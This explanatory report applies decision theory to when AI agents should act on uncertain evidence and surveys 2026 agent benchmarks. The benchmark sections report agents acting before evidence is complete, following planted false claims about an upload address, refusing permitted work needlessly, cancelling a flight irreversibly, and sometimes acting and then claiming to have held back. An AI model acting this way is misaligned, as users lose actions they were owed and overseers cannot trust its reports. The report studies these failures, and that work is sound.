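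That test can also stop an agent too soon if the agent considers only one search at a time. Two independent favourable results would bring the odds on the reminder to 8.6 to 1, just short of the required 9 to 1, and a third would bring them to 34 to 1. A series of three searches might therefore be worth running even if each one looks worthless alone.

The more a search costs, the narrower the range of probabilities in which the agent should search. If the stakes are even and a search of this quality is free, the agent should search at any probability between 0.2 and 0.8. If the search costs 0.5 units, the range narrows to between 0.25 and 0.75. At a cost of 3 units, the agent should not search at any probability and should decide whether to act based on what it already knows.

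### Good's theorem

None of the searches in the table has a negative value before costs. This fits Good's 1967 theorem that, under certain conditions, free evidence can't lower an agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given everything a gambler knows. The puzzle is why the gambler should bet using the better-informed probability when both can be correct relative to their evidence. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had included a proof in a 1954 book.

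The proof compares two ways of choosing. Without looking, an agent must pick one action to cover every possible result. If it looks, it can pick the best action for each result. In symbols, where e is a result of the observation and a is an action:

Σ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every possible result of the observation. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the inequality to taxation. If each American state adopts the tax rates that maximise its residents' income, total income must be at least as high as under any single national set of rates.

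The guarantee concerns averages, so a true report can still lead an agent to the wrong choice on a particular occasion. It also depends on several conditions:

- Looking is free, in time and lost opportunities as well as money.
- Looking doesn't change anything on which the success of the actions depends.
- The agent updates by Bayes' theorem and then picks the action with the highest expected utility.
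- The possible results exclude one another, and the agent can tell which one it got.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also lists dynamic consistency, meaning the agent will later choose as it now plans to, and some technical requirements on the agent's starting probabilities.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz shows how easily a condition of the theorem can fail. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. Finding out who the murderer is would take no effort, but it would spoil the novel, so the reader does better to choose without knowing. Gathering information can also hurt when other people respond to it. If a shop raised its price each time an agent returned to check the product page, another check would leave the user worse off, even if it took no effort.

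Ahmed and Salow's counterexample uses an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance reveals the hand's position only to within one step on either side. Two bets are available for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the position is an odd number, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Neither is worth buying before looking. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so the viewer buys the bet on even and loses. A glance leads the viewer to buy the losing bet at every position, so someone who foresees this should refuse to look.

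The example works only if viewers can't tell exactly which evidence they have, since anyone who knew that the glance had left 52 to 54 as the possible positions could work out that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers deny that this can happen. Ahmed and Salow reply that the question is open, which is enough to show that "look before you leap" isn't the truism it seems to be. They instead advise making the action depend on the answer to a question, and looking when looking is a way of doing that.

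*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) applies the value of information to retrieval and proves that retrieved information can't have negative value either. This proof also assumes that the agent responds correctly to what it retrieves, which an overconfident agent doesn't.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The simple threshold applies only when an agent must act now or never. If the agent can wait and learn more, the comparison changes, and so does the importance of being able to undo the action.

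Suppose B and H are both 10, the probability is 0.6, and the agent will learn the truth in a week. Waiting loses 1 unit. If the action is reversible, the agent can undo it next week and lose a total of 1 unit instead of 10.

| Choice | Expected result at 0.6 | Best choice when the probability is |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 6 − 4 = 2 | Above 0.9 |
| Wait, then act if the claim is true | 6 − 1 = 5 | Between 0.1 and 0.9, if the action is irreversible |
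| Act now, and undo it if the claim is false | 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 | Above 0.09, if the action is reversible |

B, H and the evidence are the same for both actions, so the simple threshold is 0.5 for each. The chance to learn raises it to 0.9 for the irreversible action, and the chance to undo lowers it to 0.09 for the reversible one.

Economists call the gain from waiting, here 5 − 2 = 3 units, the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that someone might clear for farming. An owner who commits now to preserving the forest forever gets benefits of 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. An owner who preserves it only for now can still get 320 if it proves valuable, and can otherwise clear it later for a total of 140.

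Research on business investment separately developed similar reasoning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the two versions are mathematically equivalent. Option value is never negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even an agent that cares only about average results should be slower to delete a file than to move it.

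Waiting has no such value if the agent will learn nothing in the meantime. If nobody is studying the extract in people over 70, the assistant won't know any more in a year about whether it suits the woman. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter's example is climate policy, where governments may be unable to recover money spent on controls, but warming continues while they wait for better science.

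It also describes research on forests in Costa Rica, where the value of keeping options open justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. This is only one case, but it suggests that an agent should estimate B and H at least roughly before worrying about irreversibility.

An action is reversible only if its consequences can be undone. The assistant can switch the reminder back on with one command, but it can't undo a stroke that happens while the reminder is off. A rule that classified actions by whether software can undo them would wrongly treat switching it off as safe. The consequences of ordering the extract can be undone, provided the woman doesn't take it before the assistant has checked that it is safe with her tablet.

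### Whether poor evidence should raise the threshold

The formula uses only a probability, a gain and a loss. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people like the user benefited from one extract, and 3 of 5 benefited from another. If the agent treats these shares as probabilities, it gives both extracts 0.6. Many people would still feel that the agent should be more reluctant to act on the result from five people.

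On the Bayesian view, the difference affects the value of searching but not the threshold for acting. Suppose five more people try each extract and none of them benefits. The probability that the well-tested extract helps falls only from 0.600 to 0.597, while the probability for the other falls from 0.6 to 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, only the decision about the poorly tested extract would change, so further evidence is worth much more for that extract. But if the agent can't search or wait, it should treat the two extracts alike.

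One objection is that the estimate of 0.6 for the poorly tested extract is close to arbitrary because it rests on so little evidence. If an agent starts by expecting 2 in 10 people to benefit, and gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed people, its estimate would be 0.33 for the poorly tested extract and still 0.60 for the other. Thin evidence should leave the agent closer to its initial estimate, which explains much of the reluctance to use the poorly tested extract without changing the threshold. An agent that lowers its probability because a study is weak, and then requires a higher probability for the same reason, counts the weakness twice.

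John Maynard Keynes thought that a conclusion's probability might not be enough to decide whether to act on it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he distinguished that probability from the weight of the evidence, meaning how much relevant evidence there is compared with what remains unknown. New evidence can lower a probability while adding weight. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out that Keynes later used "very uncertain" to mean something other than "very improbable".

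Torsell quotes Keynes asking whether, given two equal probabilities, people should prefer to act on the one based on more knowledge. Keynes called the question "highly perplexing" and doubted that the advice to gather and use all available information fully answered it. But he offered no rule for trading the amount of evidence against probability, so an agent can't tell how much to penalise an action for thin evidence. It is also unclear why thin evidence should favour doing nothing, since a decision not to act rests on the same evidence.

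The economist Daniel Ellsberg posed a more definite challenge. His best-known example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. These people seem to prefer known chances to unknown ones, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people have no wish to change them. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) explain in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that these choices conflict with the idea that probabilities can represent a person's uncertain beliefs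 at all.

An agent can follow this attitude by using a range of probabilities and choosing the action whose worst expected result is best. If the assistant thinks the chance that the extract would help is between 0.1 and 0.6, the expected result of ordering it ranges from −0.8 to 5.2. The worst case is below zero, so the assistant wouldn't order it. An agent that used the midpoint, 0.35, would order it and expect to gain 2.2.

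Planning for the worst end of the probability range is appealing when someone else, such as a seller or an attacker, chooses what the agent sees, because the true probability may then lie at that end. In other settings, an agent that always follows this rule will turn down many small gambles that would be profitable on average. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that, under the same rule, free information can have a negative value if the agent must act on the signal, but not if it can ignore the signal. Software that follows the rule and automatically acts on whatever a tool returns can therefore be harmed by free information.

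Worst-case reasoning doesn't always favour inaction either. If a patient will probably die without treatment, the worst case may be leaving them untreated.

The Bayesian answer seems the better default because it makes clear how poor evidence affects both the probability and the value of searching. A range is still useful as a check. The assistant should leave the reminder on at any probability from 0.1 to 0.6, so it needs no better estimate for that decision. But its threshold for ordering, 0.17, lies inside that range, so a quick search on safety and effect would be sensible before it orders.

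### Strong and conditional recommendations

GRADE ties the strength of a recommendation to the certainty of the evidence, which seems at first to be the opposite view. Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. When certainty is low, they make conditional ones except in special circumstances. Cochrane reports that the new GRADE Book makes major changes to the method based on decision thresholds.

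According to Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013) in *GRADE guidelines*, panels make a strong recommendation when they believe that all or almost all informed people would choose the recommended option, and a conditional, or weak, one when they believe that most would but a substantial number wouldn't. For example, almost every informed woman planning a pregnancy would take folate, which is cheap, has no proven side effects and prevents serious birth defects. Most women with early breast cancer would choose chemotherapy after surgery, but a substantial number decide that a small gain in survival isn't worth the side effects.

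People value benefits and harms differently, so each person has their own B, H and threshold. A recommendation is strong when the probability is on the same side of almost everyone's threshold, and conditional when people's thresholds fall on both sides of it. Low certainty usually makes a recommendation conditional because a wide range of plausible probabilities is likely to include many people's thresholds, but acting may still be right for some people.

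GRADE also lists five situations in which evidence of low or very low certainty can support a strong recommendation. Schünemann and colleagues describe them as cases in which a panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. The examples below come from a table by Guyatt in MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*.

| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation | Does the formula predict it? |
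|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening illness, uncertain benefit | Oseltamivir for avian influenza | For treatment | Yes |
| Uncertain benefit, established harm | Azathioprine with prednisone for lung scarring | Against treatment | Only if the benefit is improbable or barely exceeds the harm |
| Benefits apparently equal, one option clearly less harmful | Antibiotics instead of radiotherapy for an early stomach lymphoma | For the gentler option | Only if a real advantage of the harsher option is improbable |
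| Benefits known to be similar, one option possibly more harmful | Certain newer blood thinners in pregnancy | Against the suspect option | Yes |
| Possible catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against treatment | Yes, if the harm is grave enough for its probability |

In a life-threatening illness, B is so large that the threshold is very low. If B is 98 and H is 2, a 2% chance of benefit is enough to act. For the suspect blood thinners, the threshold is close to 1. Suppose the claim is that the newer drug is as safe for the baby as the established one. Both work equally well, so choosing the newer drug gains almost nothing even if the claim is true. For testosterone, if the gain is 1 and the loss from a spreading cancer is 99, the threshold is 0.99, so a 2% chance of that harm rules out the treatment.

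The formula doesn't settle the other two situations. Suppose a treatment brings 10 units of benefit if it works and does 6 units of harm either way. B is then 4, H is 6, and the threshold is 0.6. Even when certainty about the benefit is low, the probability that the treatment works could be 0.7, which is high enough to justify treatment under the formula. Guyatt's table resolves this with a value judgement that the established harm matters much more than the uncertain benefit. For the lymphoma, radiotherapy would be worth its extra harm if it cured many more patients, so the strong recommendation for antibiotics assumes that this is unlikely.

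The formula also covers a kind of case that the list omits. An inexpensive, harmless treatment that might help a little has a low threshold, so the formula supports using it on weak evidence, but under GRADE the recommendation would normally be conditional. One reason may be that a strong recommendation does more harm than a conditional one if it is wrong. Andrews and colleagues explain that health systems can adopt strong recommendations as policy and use them to measure the quality of care, while doctors may spend less time discussing the decision with each patient.

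Andrews and colleagues advise doctors to spend more time on decisions that involve a conditional recommendation, to make sure the choice fits the patient's values. An agent that finds such a recommendation can do the same by asking before it acts. It shouldn't read the recommendation as a warning against the treatment or as permission to go ahead for everyone.

### Whose values set the threshold

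If H and B set the threshold, deciding that there is enough evidence is partly a judgement about what matters. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this is true of science in general:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
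5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

In Rudner's example, we would demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in 1956, arguing that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept them. The same finding may be used for many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. The scientist can report a probability of 0.35 and let each user apply their own threshold. An assistant that wrote "the extract works" would have applied a threshold for the woman, perhaps without knowing how she would use the answer.

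Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.35 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.35, which requires deciding that the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey's supporters can answer that having a degree of belief doesn't require accepting a further claim about it. That seems right, but the adviser's work still involves value judgements. Someone has to decide how long to search and which harms to look for, and the worth of another search depends on B and H.

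Jeffrey's division of labour works when one party advises and another acts. An agent that does both can't just report a probability, because it applies a threshold whether or not it places the order.

The woman's values are the natural starting point, since she will live with the result and evidence can't supply them. Andrews and colleagues describe two guideline panels that used the same trial to compare aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug that also prevents clots. The panel on stroke recommended clopidogrel because it placed a high value on a small reduction in strokes. The panel on diseased leg arteries recommended aspirin because it placed a high value on avoiding large costs for small benefits. Both recommendations were appropriate given those values, and readers could see why they differed because each panel had stated its values. If an agent adopted either panel's values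 without saying so, its user would see which drug it bought but not why.

Other people's values can matter as well as hers. A developer may reasonably forbid its agents to change anything connected with prescribed medicine, whatever a user's threshold, because it is responsible for mistakes across many users and can't check each user's circumstances. A shop that pays for referrals also has an interest in the order, but that interest should not count towards her B or H.

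She asked the assistant to do whatever makes sense, so it has authority to act but knows little about how she weighs money, effort and risk. It can check whether those preferences would change each decision. At a probability of 0.35, an action is worthwhile when H is less than 0.54 times B. If B is 10, switching off the reminder would require H to be below 5.4, and no one would plausibly rate the risk of an untreated stroke that low against the convenience of taking one less tablet. The assistant can therefore leave the reminder on without asking. For the order, H might be 2 for someone who doesn't mind returning a parcel and 8 for someone on a tight budget who finds returns exhausting. The threshold would be 0.17 for the first person and 0.44 for the second. Because 0.35 falls between them, the assistant should tell her the probability and the price and let her choose.

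## Whether agents establish enough before they act

The action threshold is how probable a claim must be before an agent acts on it. Many actions also depend on simple facts that the agent could look up first, such as whether a shop has already refunded a customer. Several 2026 benchmarks test whether agents look them up.

### Supported actions

A consequential action is supported if the agent established every fact the action requires, about the right object, before taking it. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Suppose she has two charges of $49.99, C1 and C2, and asks for a refund of C2. The agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it still qualifies for a refund, and how much it was.

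If the agent reads only C1's record and then refunds $49.99 on C2, the refund may be correct in every detail. But the agent would have sent the same refund even if C2 had been a separate purchase. Its evidence was about the wrong charge, which is an extreme case of what GRADE calls indirectness. A test that checks only the final state of the account would count the refund as a success.

### SafeActBench

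Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases from customer service, engineering, law and finance, research, smart homes and health care. Each case has a hidden list of facts that the agent must establish. A rule-based program, not a language model, checks the agent's tool calls against this list.

The researchers tested five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran each model in two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to its tools, making ten set-ups.

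| Task | Cases | Success rates across the ten set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a proposed action should go ahead | 86 | 78% to 98% |
| Investigate, then correctly take no action | 175 | 34% to 73% |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 31% to 61% |
| Take several actions in a fixed order | 132 | 12% to 65% |
| Take several actions, some of which depend on others | 132 | 34% to 66% |

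Nine of the ten set-ups judged more than 80% of the proposed actions correctly. But when agents had to investigate and take one action themselves, 37% to 67% of those that attempted an action did so before the evidence was complete. The figure was 39% or 43% for Claude Opus 5, depending on the harness, and 46% or 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents that waited for the evidence usually acted correctly, with success rates of at least 93% in nine of the ten set-ups and 83% in the tenth. One exception was a GPT-5.6 Sol run that looked up a bibliography's identifier and then submitted a different one.

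When the right course was to do nothing, agents often stopped before they had found out why. This happened in 22% to 63% of such cases, depending on the set-up. Stopping this early does no immediate harm, but the agent can't tell its user what is wrong, and it would also have stopped if the action had been fine.

The scoring is strict enough that one Claude run failed for reporting a request as blocked instead of deferred, even though it had finished its investigation and correctly took no action. The scores also depend on the researchers' lists of required facts. When members of the team independently reviewed 300 of the models' actions, they disagreed with the scoring program on only five, so it seems reliable, at least by the team's own standards.

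Agents are better at judging proposed actions than at completing cases on their own, partly because completing a case takes more work. On 100 single-action cases, three set-ups judged 95% to 99% of the proposed actions correctly when given all the evidence, but completed only 28% to 52% of the same cases on their own. In another test, agents received the proposed action and only had to find the evidence and give a verdict. Giving them the evidence too improved accuracy by only 5 to 22 percentage points in seven of the eight set-ups with enough data, and reduced it in the eighth. The second test was also easier to pass, because an agent could reach the right verdict without making every check on the list.

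### When a record is missing

In 43 of the single-action cases, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable. They tested DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, each in its own company's harness. The agents acted less often than when the record was available, but still acted in about half the episodes. In 65 of the 66 episodes with an action, the agent had queried the tool that should have held the record, though it may not have detected that the record was missing.

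The researchers then tried several ways of changing the agents' behaviour without supplying the record.

| Condition | DeepSeek acted | GLM acted | Qwen acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| Warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| Relevant tool responses shown together | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| Requester says the record has been checked and is fine | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

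The warning had no clear effect on any model, but the requester's assurance made all three act much less. This may be because the assurance draws attention to a particular record, while the warning is general. Showing the relevant tool responses together also draws attention to the gap, but it clearly reduced action only for Qwen. Alternatively, the agents may have become suspicious when the requester vouched for a record they couldn't find. A neutral message naming the missing record would help separate these explanations.

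A developer therefore shouldn't expect a general warning in an agent's instructions to prevent unsupported actions. The effect of the assurance doesn't show good judgement either, because someone's word can be evidence. If the woman tells her assistant that her pharmacist has approved the extract, the assistant should become more confident that the extract is safe, even if it would still check with the pharmacist.

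### Stale and false observations

A record can also be present but wrong. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that has to upload a payment report to a given web address. It comes across a claim that the address is out of date and that the agent should use another. The original address still works, and the agent could check this before uploading.

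Sheng and colleagues built EnvTrustBench, a benchmark of 55 cases based on 11 scenarios of this kind, and ran each case five times in each of 14 set-ups, which used six models between them. The agents followed the false path in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83%. The best set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, did so in 55% of its runs, and the worst, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, in 96%. Results varied widely by task even in the best set-up, which never took the false path when deciding whether a database migration could go ahead but always did when choosing which billing records to use.

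These are stress tests, and Sheng and colleagues warn against reading the figures as failure rates in ordinary use. Every case contains a misleading claim, and the researchers used each round's results to guide the design of the next.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports a much more encouraging result from a test that took successful runs on factual questions, replaced one important tool output with a faulty one, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. The test covered 3,175 runs on three models, and 87.5% of those judged still reached the correct answer, mostly without the agent mentioning the problem. The agents could keep searching before they answered, and the test excluded questions they had originally failed. Agents may therefore recover well from a false observation if they collect more evidence, but that doesn't help when they act on the observation straight away.

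Current harnesses do little to make agents check evidence before acting. Sheng and colleagues inspected the code of Gemini CLI, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenCode. All four can block a command or ask for approval before running it, but none can require the agent to verify a claim or trace its origin. A user who approves the upload sees where the file will go, but may not learn that the address came from an unverified note.

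### Restraint and needless refusal

An agent could pass any test of restraint by never acting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but in the other, a single change means it should refuse or ask for clarification. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

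The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. On average, the models were right on 81% of the tasks that called for action and 59% of those that called for restraint. Gemini showed the same pattern, with 91% on action and 65% on restraint. Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4% of the pairs correctly but did slightly better on restraint (79%) than on action (77%). Some of its failures to act may have been ordinary mistakes, but others were probably needless refusals.

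Of the reasons to stop, conflicting evidence was the hardest for agents to recognise, with an average of 28% of pairs correct, and missing tools were the easiest, at 67%. In one case of conflicting evidence, a file's details dated a policy to 2024 but the official register listed the 2025 version. Where the reason to stop emerged only during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had already seen it in a tool's output.

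Some agents flagged a problem only after taking an action they couldn't undo. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back, which is especially dangerous because the user has no reason to check.

Under the threshold formula, an agent should usually demand more evidence before changing something than before writing a report. The models showed almost no sign of this. When they should have held back, they refused 63% of the time on tasks that would change something and 62% of the time on tasks that only asked for information.

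Liu and colleagues also describe *Agentic Abstention*, a study of whether agents stop when they can't succeed. *Agentic Abstention* adapted existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering to include impossible tasks. Some had instructions that were too vague or assumed something false, and others lacked a necessary item in the environment. The study measured both whether and how quickly agents stopped, since an agent that continues with an impossible task wastes effort and may change things along the way.

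Measures that prevent agents from acting too early can make them more likely to refuse needlessly. In SafeActBench, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of the single-action cases in one harness and wrongly took no action in 1%. In the other harness, those rates were 29% and 37%, so its overall failure rate was almost the same.

An agent that lacks a fact can usually try to find it out, which is better than acting without it or refusing. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this, using 300 pairs of tasks in which the same request is allowed in one situation and forbidden in the other. For example, a payment may be under the authorisation limit in one task and over it in the other. The benchmark removes such facts from the tools' responses, but agents can request them from a separate audit tool.

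Access to the audit tool reduced forbidden actions in all ten models, including GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. But agents used it inconsistently, and some still refused after it showed that the action was allowed. The model that best resisted acting on incomplete evidence was not the best at finding the missing facts and then acting correctly.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Running an agent several times to see if it keeps reaching the same answer can be a misleading check of whether it has enough evidence, as Mehta and Datta (2026) show in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They ran Llama-3.1-70B, an older open-weight model, ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its internal activity at the fourth step. When that activity was similar across runs, the runs also tended to be similar in length.

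But the runs could be just as stable when the answer was wrong as when it was right. On 21 of the 94 questions with enough data, the model was right at most 20% of the time but gave the same wrong answer in at least 60% of its runs. Its internal activity on those questions was about as consistent as on the 62 it usually got right.

Much of this consistency came from runs retrieving the same evidence. Ten runs that read the same misleading page are no more independent than ten websites that copied it. Telling the model to commit to a strategy before continuing didn't help either, since accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% without it.

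### Postponing the action

Instead of trusting an agent to know when it has seen enough, a developer can have software check. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, built such a system, called ECLoop, for agents that fix bugs. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the bug report and an outline of the code, then lists what the agent should examine before it edits anything or submits a fix. One condition might be to read every function that calls the one it wants to change.
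2. ECLoop uses a map of the code to turn each condition into named functions and files. It drops any condition that it can't check.
3. As the agent works, fixed rules compare its commands and their results with the list. The agent sees which conditions remain.
4. If the agent tries to edit or submit too early, ECLoop postpones the action and tells it what is missing. After three postponements, it lets the action through and records the unmet conditions.

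Xu and colleagues tested two models in two harnesses on 500 real bugs.

| Model and harness | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Newly solved | No longer solved | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
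| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex CLI | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

The agents used fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) even though ECLoop added checks, probably because they spent less time on fixes that wouldn't work, and running costs fell by 1.5% to 10.2%. The main drawback was that the agent in each set-up failed to solve 9 to 16 bugs it had solved without ECLoop. In mini-swe-agent, these failures came after the agent had used up its three postponements and ECLoop had let a poorly supported change through.

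Advice helped the models, and letting the system postpone an action helped further. On a sample of 100 bugs, GPT-5-mini solved 47 alone, 58 when it was shown the missing conditions but could ignore them, and 68 with the full system. Having the models review their own fixes afterwards slightly reduced the number of bugs solved.

ECLoop still relies on the model that fixes the bug to list the conditions. If the model fails to identify a check as important when fixing the bug, it may also leave that check off the list. Vague bug reports make omissions more likely, and the reports in this test were fairly clear. ECLoop can verify that the agent opened a file, but not that it understood what it read.

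These problems would be worse for the woman's assistant. A map of the code can show every function that calls another, but no such map lists everything to check before someone stops taking a tablet. The model might not know, for example, that some blood pressure drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly. It would also be a bad rule for her reminder to let an action through after three postponements.

Lin and colleagues tried a remedy that leaves more to the agent, which writes down its open questions, records the answers, and cites them when it proposes an action. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rose from 53% to 74% on single actions but fell from 64% to 33% on tasks with several interdependent actions. A version that collected much of the evidence automatically raised the overall score in all ten set-ups, though by at most one point in seven.

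### Weak evidence instead of missing facts

Most of these benchmarks test whether an agent finds a fact that one authoritative record would settle. EnvTrustBench adds conflicting sources, but the agent can always find out which one is right. In the supplement case, no record settles whether the extract suits the woman. Even after a perfect search, the assistant would have evidence of uneven quality and would have to decide what it justifies. The tests of source preferences varied source quality, but they mostly measured which text or product a model chose.

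In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) study a problem closer to this one. In each of their 324 scenarios, a model has to decide whether to rely on a partner who is sometimes wrong, check the partner's work or help them. Chu and Huang specified the costs and probabilities, so they could calculate the best choice exactly. Giving the seven models the correct probabilities prevented some mistakes but introduced others, so better estimates alone didn't ensure better decisions.

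Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, gave 12 models a question whose answer was impossible to predict. They committed to an answer 6.5% of the time at first, rising to 54% as the evidence offered became more elaborate. Invented figures could produce this rise. A condition such as "find evidence that the extract is safe with her tablet" would be little protection, because a planted page with impressive numbers could satisfy it. The condition would need to specify what kind of evidence counts, such as a publicly registered trial in people taking the same drug.

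A benchmark could keep the two actions fixed and vary only the evidence. It might give the assistant the seller's blog alone, then add the mouse study, the small trial, the systematic review and finally a large trial in women her age. A good agent would start ordering the extract at some point in that series, but would need much stronger evidence before turning off the reminder.
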